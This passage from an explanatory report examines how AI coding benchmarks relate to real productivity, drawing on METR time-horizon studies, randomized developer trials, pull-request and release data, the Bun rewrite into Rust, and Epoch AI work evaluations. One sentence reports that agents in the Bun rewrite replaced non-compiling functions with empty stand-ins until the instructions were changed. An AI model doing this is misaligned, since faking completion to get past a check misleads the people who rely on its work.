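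Even METR's 1.5-hour estimate probably overstates how well o3 handles everyday work. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by computer, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The people it timed were also new to the material, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would have been faster.

### Contest problems on the same scale

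METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, found that models' horizons were not much longer on contest problems than on METR's software tasks. They should have been if contest skill had run far ahead of practical skill. The study estimated horizons for nine benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Contest programming, contest maths, science questions and METR's own tasks all had horizons between about 50 minutes and a little over 200, and these were doubling every two to six months. Operating a computer through its screen was the outlier, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

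This is the best evidence against a simple division between puzzles and practical work, but it has weaknesses. METR did not time people on every benchmark, and it warns that the trends are sensitive to its estimates of task length. For the maths contests, the estimates came from one author, Thomas Kwa, who attempted some problems and judged how long others should take. Contest horizons also depend on who is timed far more than horizons for routine work do, because an ordinary engineer might need all day for a problem that takes a leading contestant 20 minutes, or be unable to solve it.

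The curves also have different shapes. On LiveCodeBench, b was well above 0.6, so models did better on short problems and worse on long ones than models with the same horizon would on METR's tasks. METR suspects that hard contest problems are harder for reasons mostly unrelated to length.

The study provides less evidence about repository work. Its SWE-bench Verified data omit o1 and o3, the two models whose comparison matters most here. Every software benchmark in it, including METR's own, uses automatically scored tasks, so similar horizons on contest problems and METR's tasks may only show that models do about equally well on two kinds of well-defined work.

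### Horizons since o3

In April 2025, shortly after the o3 result, a METR researcher guessed that horizons would double every three or four months on well-defined tasks, where reinforcement learning is easier to apply, but would keep to the long-term pace of doubling every seven months on more realistic tasks. Over a year, doubling every three and a half months multiplies a horizon by about 11, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 3.3. The researcher had also noticed a growing gap between what models could do on well-defined tasks and how much they helped with METR's own codebase. The researcher expected the faster trend to break at some point, perhaps when laboratories learned to apply reinforcement learning to realistic tasks.

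The forecast for well-defined tasks held up well. The researcher calculated that, at the faster pace, horizons would reach 16 hours, more than ten times o3's, in about 12 months, and that METR's tasks would then be too short to measure them. In May 2026, 13 months later, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

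Researchers have since tested models on much longer projects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports on MirrorCode, a benchmark developed with METR in which models work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, so length alone is no longer the barrier it was for o3. But the original program defines exactly what the copy should do, so MirrorCode can't test the forecast of slower progress on work where someone still has to decide what to build.

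## Whether AI tools made developers faster

OpenAI and the sceptics can agree that o3 scored well on contest problems and fairly well on repository tasks. They disagree about whether high scores lead to useful work in real projects. A benchmark can't settle this, because it grades the code but doesn't measure the time a person spends explaining the task and checking the result. Several groups of researchers have therefore measured how AI tools affect developers' speed.

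### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

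Each developer listed real tasks from their project, mostly bug fixes and new features that they expected to take up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed on each task. Developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks and couldn't use AI on the other 110. Because they had fixed the list before this assignment, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into several. The measured time included any changes that the project's reviewers asked for.

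Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and specialists in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The 19% comes from a regression on the time T that each task took:

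log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The fractional change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase means β is about 0.17. The formula includes the forecast because, by chance, the AI group got slightly harder tasks. Without that correction, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

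### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it when it wasn't helping. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had the most experience with. The projects were large and complex. The AI's output was unreliable: developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. The models also didn't have access to information that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older software.

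The trial was too small to test each explanation separately, so the researchers treat all of this as suggestive. They also labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts.

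The 44% of developers who had already used Cursor, the AI code editor most participants chose, slowed down about as much as the rest, which is evidence against lack of practice as the explanation. One developer with more than 50 hours of practice did get roughly 25% faster, but a second, who reported after publication having had more than 100 hours, slowed down. With both counted, the estimated change in speed for developers with more than 50 hours is about zero.

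One participant, Domenic Denicola, described the trial in an essay. Denicola maintains jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript, and completed 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI allowed. Two of those nine took far longer than estimated. Speeding up the test suite took more than four hours instead of 30 minutes, and a batch of new tests took more than four hours instead of one. Tasks without AI also ran over or under their estimates, and Denicola warns against reading much into any single task.

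Denicola was most surprised by how poorly the AI's code fitted the project's style. The models had many examples in neighbouring folders but still left out links to the bugs they were testing and added needless comments. After several rounds of rewriting the prompt, Denicola could get three or four good tests in a row before the output deteriorated and the session needed a restart. Models also relied on outdated knowledge of web standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that the relevant standard doesn't contain, even after Denicola objected.

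Denicola concluded that AI was "a drag on velocity, while subjectively feeling like a speedup". With AI, repetitive work became a sort of game, which made it more fun but probably no quicker.

### The trial did not test o3

The models that Becker and colleagues list do not include o3. Developers mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they finished most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before OpenAI released o3. Denicola used o3-mini, but only for a side question about speeding up some text-handling code.

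The trial therefore bears on the general link between benchmark scores and usefulness, but it can't show that o3's Codeforces rating was misleading. If anything, the choice of models makes the result stronger evidence against benchmarks of repository work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest contest rating in DeepSeek's comparison and the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, so it should have helped developers if repository scores were a good guide to usefulness.

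Good scores and a slowdown can both be real, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a developer needs T minutes to do a task by hand. Trying AI first costs c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and produces a usable change with probability p. If the attempt fails, the developer starts again by hand. The expected time is then

c + (1 − p)·T

which is less than T only if c is less than p·T. With p at 50%, a developer who would need an hour by hand saves time only if trying AI takes less than 30 minutes. A newcomer who would need three hours can spend up to 90 minutes on it and still break even.

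SWE-bench Verified measures something like p and leaves out c and T. Developers who know a project well have a small T, so they have little time to save. They may also face a lower p than the benchmark suggests, because their projects demand more than passing tests. In METR's later review, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Becker and colleagues had early evidence of this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on tasks from some of the trial's projects, often got the core of the change right but left out documentation and important tests, or broke the formatting rules.

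The arithmetic also suggests that AI should help most on new projects and unfamiliar code. The researchers say their results are consistent with large gains there.

### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including some smaller and newer ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones.

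| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone AI might have made no difference. METR still thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the study missed the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. More developers than before refused to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

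Some developers left tasks unfinished that they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concludes that developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much faster.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tries to estimate the time savings missing from the experiment's data. The estimated saving is 6% across all the published data, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. If half of the relevant work was missing from the data and resembled these favourable cases, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour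 a large effect and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess, but even that figure is far below what many developers report.

### What technical workers believe

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, which would mean taking 67% less time. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

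METR considers value a better measure than speed. Someone might use AI to build a data dashboard much faster than usual, but the extra speed is worth little if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

METR has doubts about the value figures too. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

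Respondents also estimated, in retrospect, that their gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times. Developers in the first trial believed they had a similar gain while AI was slowing them down. The respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimate may be accurate, but the similarity is a reason to be cautious about such recollections.

### Twice as many pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used company records, which don't depend on developers' memories, to follow 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, so it was a favourable place to look for gains.

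The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this growth might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Output rose about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and rose further as they used it more.

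This estimate is less reliable than one from a randomized trial, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute some of AI's growing effect to general changes over time.

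Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern programming tools, which may explain part of the difference. METR's first trial found a slowdown in projects that were about ten years old on average, so both results suggest that AI helps least with old code.

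The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers probably didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that got any human review dropped from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Nobody measured how much the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

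### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra code further. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work unattended, the increases were:

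| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release, and AI has sped up those stages much less. They describe each stage with a formula that combines the output X of the stage before it with human effort H. Their estimates imply that one is a poor substitute for the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two had equal weight, the formula would be

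Y = (½·X^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, doubling X while human effort (H) stays the same raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of X raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the gain has a ceiling under any weights as long as people are needed at the next stage.

The researchers also checked four marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, which accounts for a large part of programmers' work.

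Demirer and colleagues did not assign tools at random either, so a developer might have adopted an agent just as a busy project began. They matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks to reduce this problem. A busy period also seems unlikely to explain the drop from 180% to 30%, since it should increase releases too.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

AI tools can speed up development much more when a project already has a reliable way of checking the code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that the work would have taken a small team a year, but it took 11 days with Claude.

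Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for mistakes. The first full attempt to compile the program produced about 16,000 errors. Claude worked through these and then through the failures in Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

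The work still needed supervision. When some functions wouldn't compile, the agents began replacing them with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change the instructions. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used a version of the model that was not yet public. Even so, the Rust version has been in real use since June 2026, when Anthropic put it into Claude Code, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own installed copy.

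As in MirrorCode, the old program served as the specification for the new one. Sumner still had to make choices that tests can't measure, such as keeping the new code close to the old so that the team could maintain it.

### Equal scores, unequal work

Models with similar overall scores can still differ at particular kinds of work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates versions for separate fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, and set a record in mathematics. Despite that record, it trailed on software engineering, 164 to 167, though both gaps are small.

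Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

The next versions of the two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November and roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch AI employee on any task. In research, they tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The tasks come from one organisation and most aren't programming, so the 17-point gap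 may not apply to a software team.
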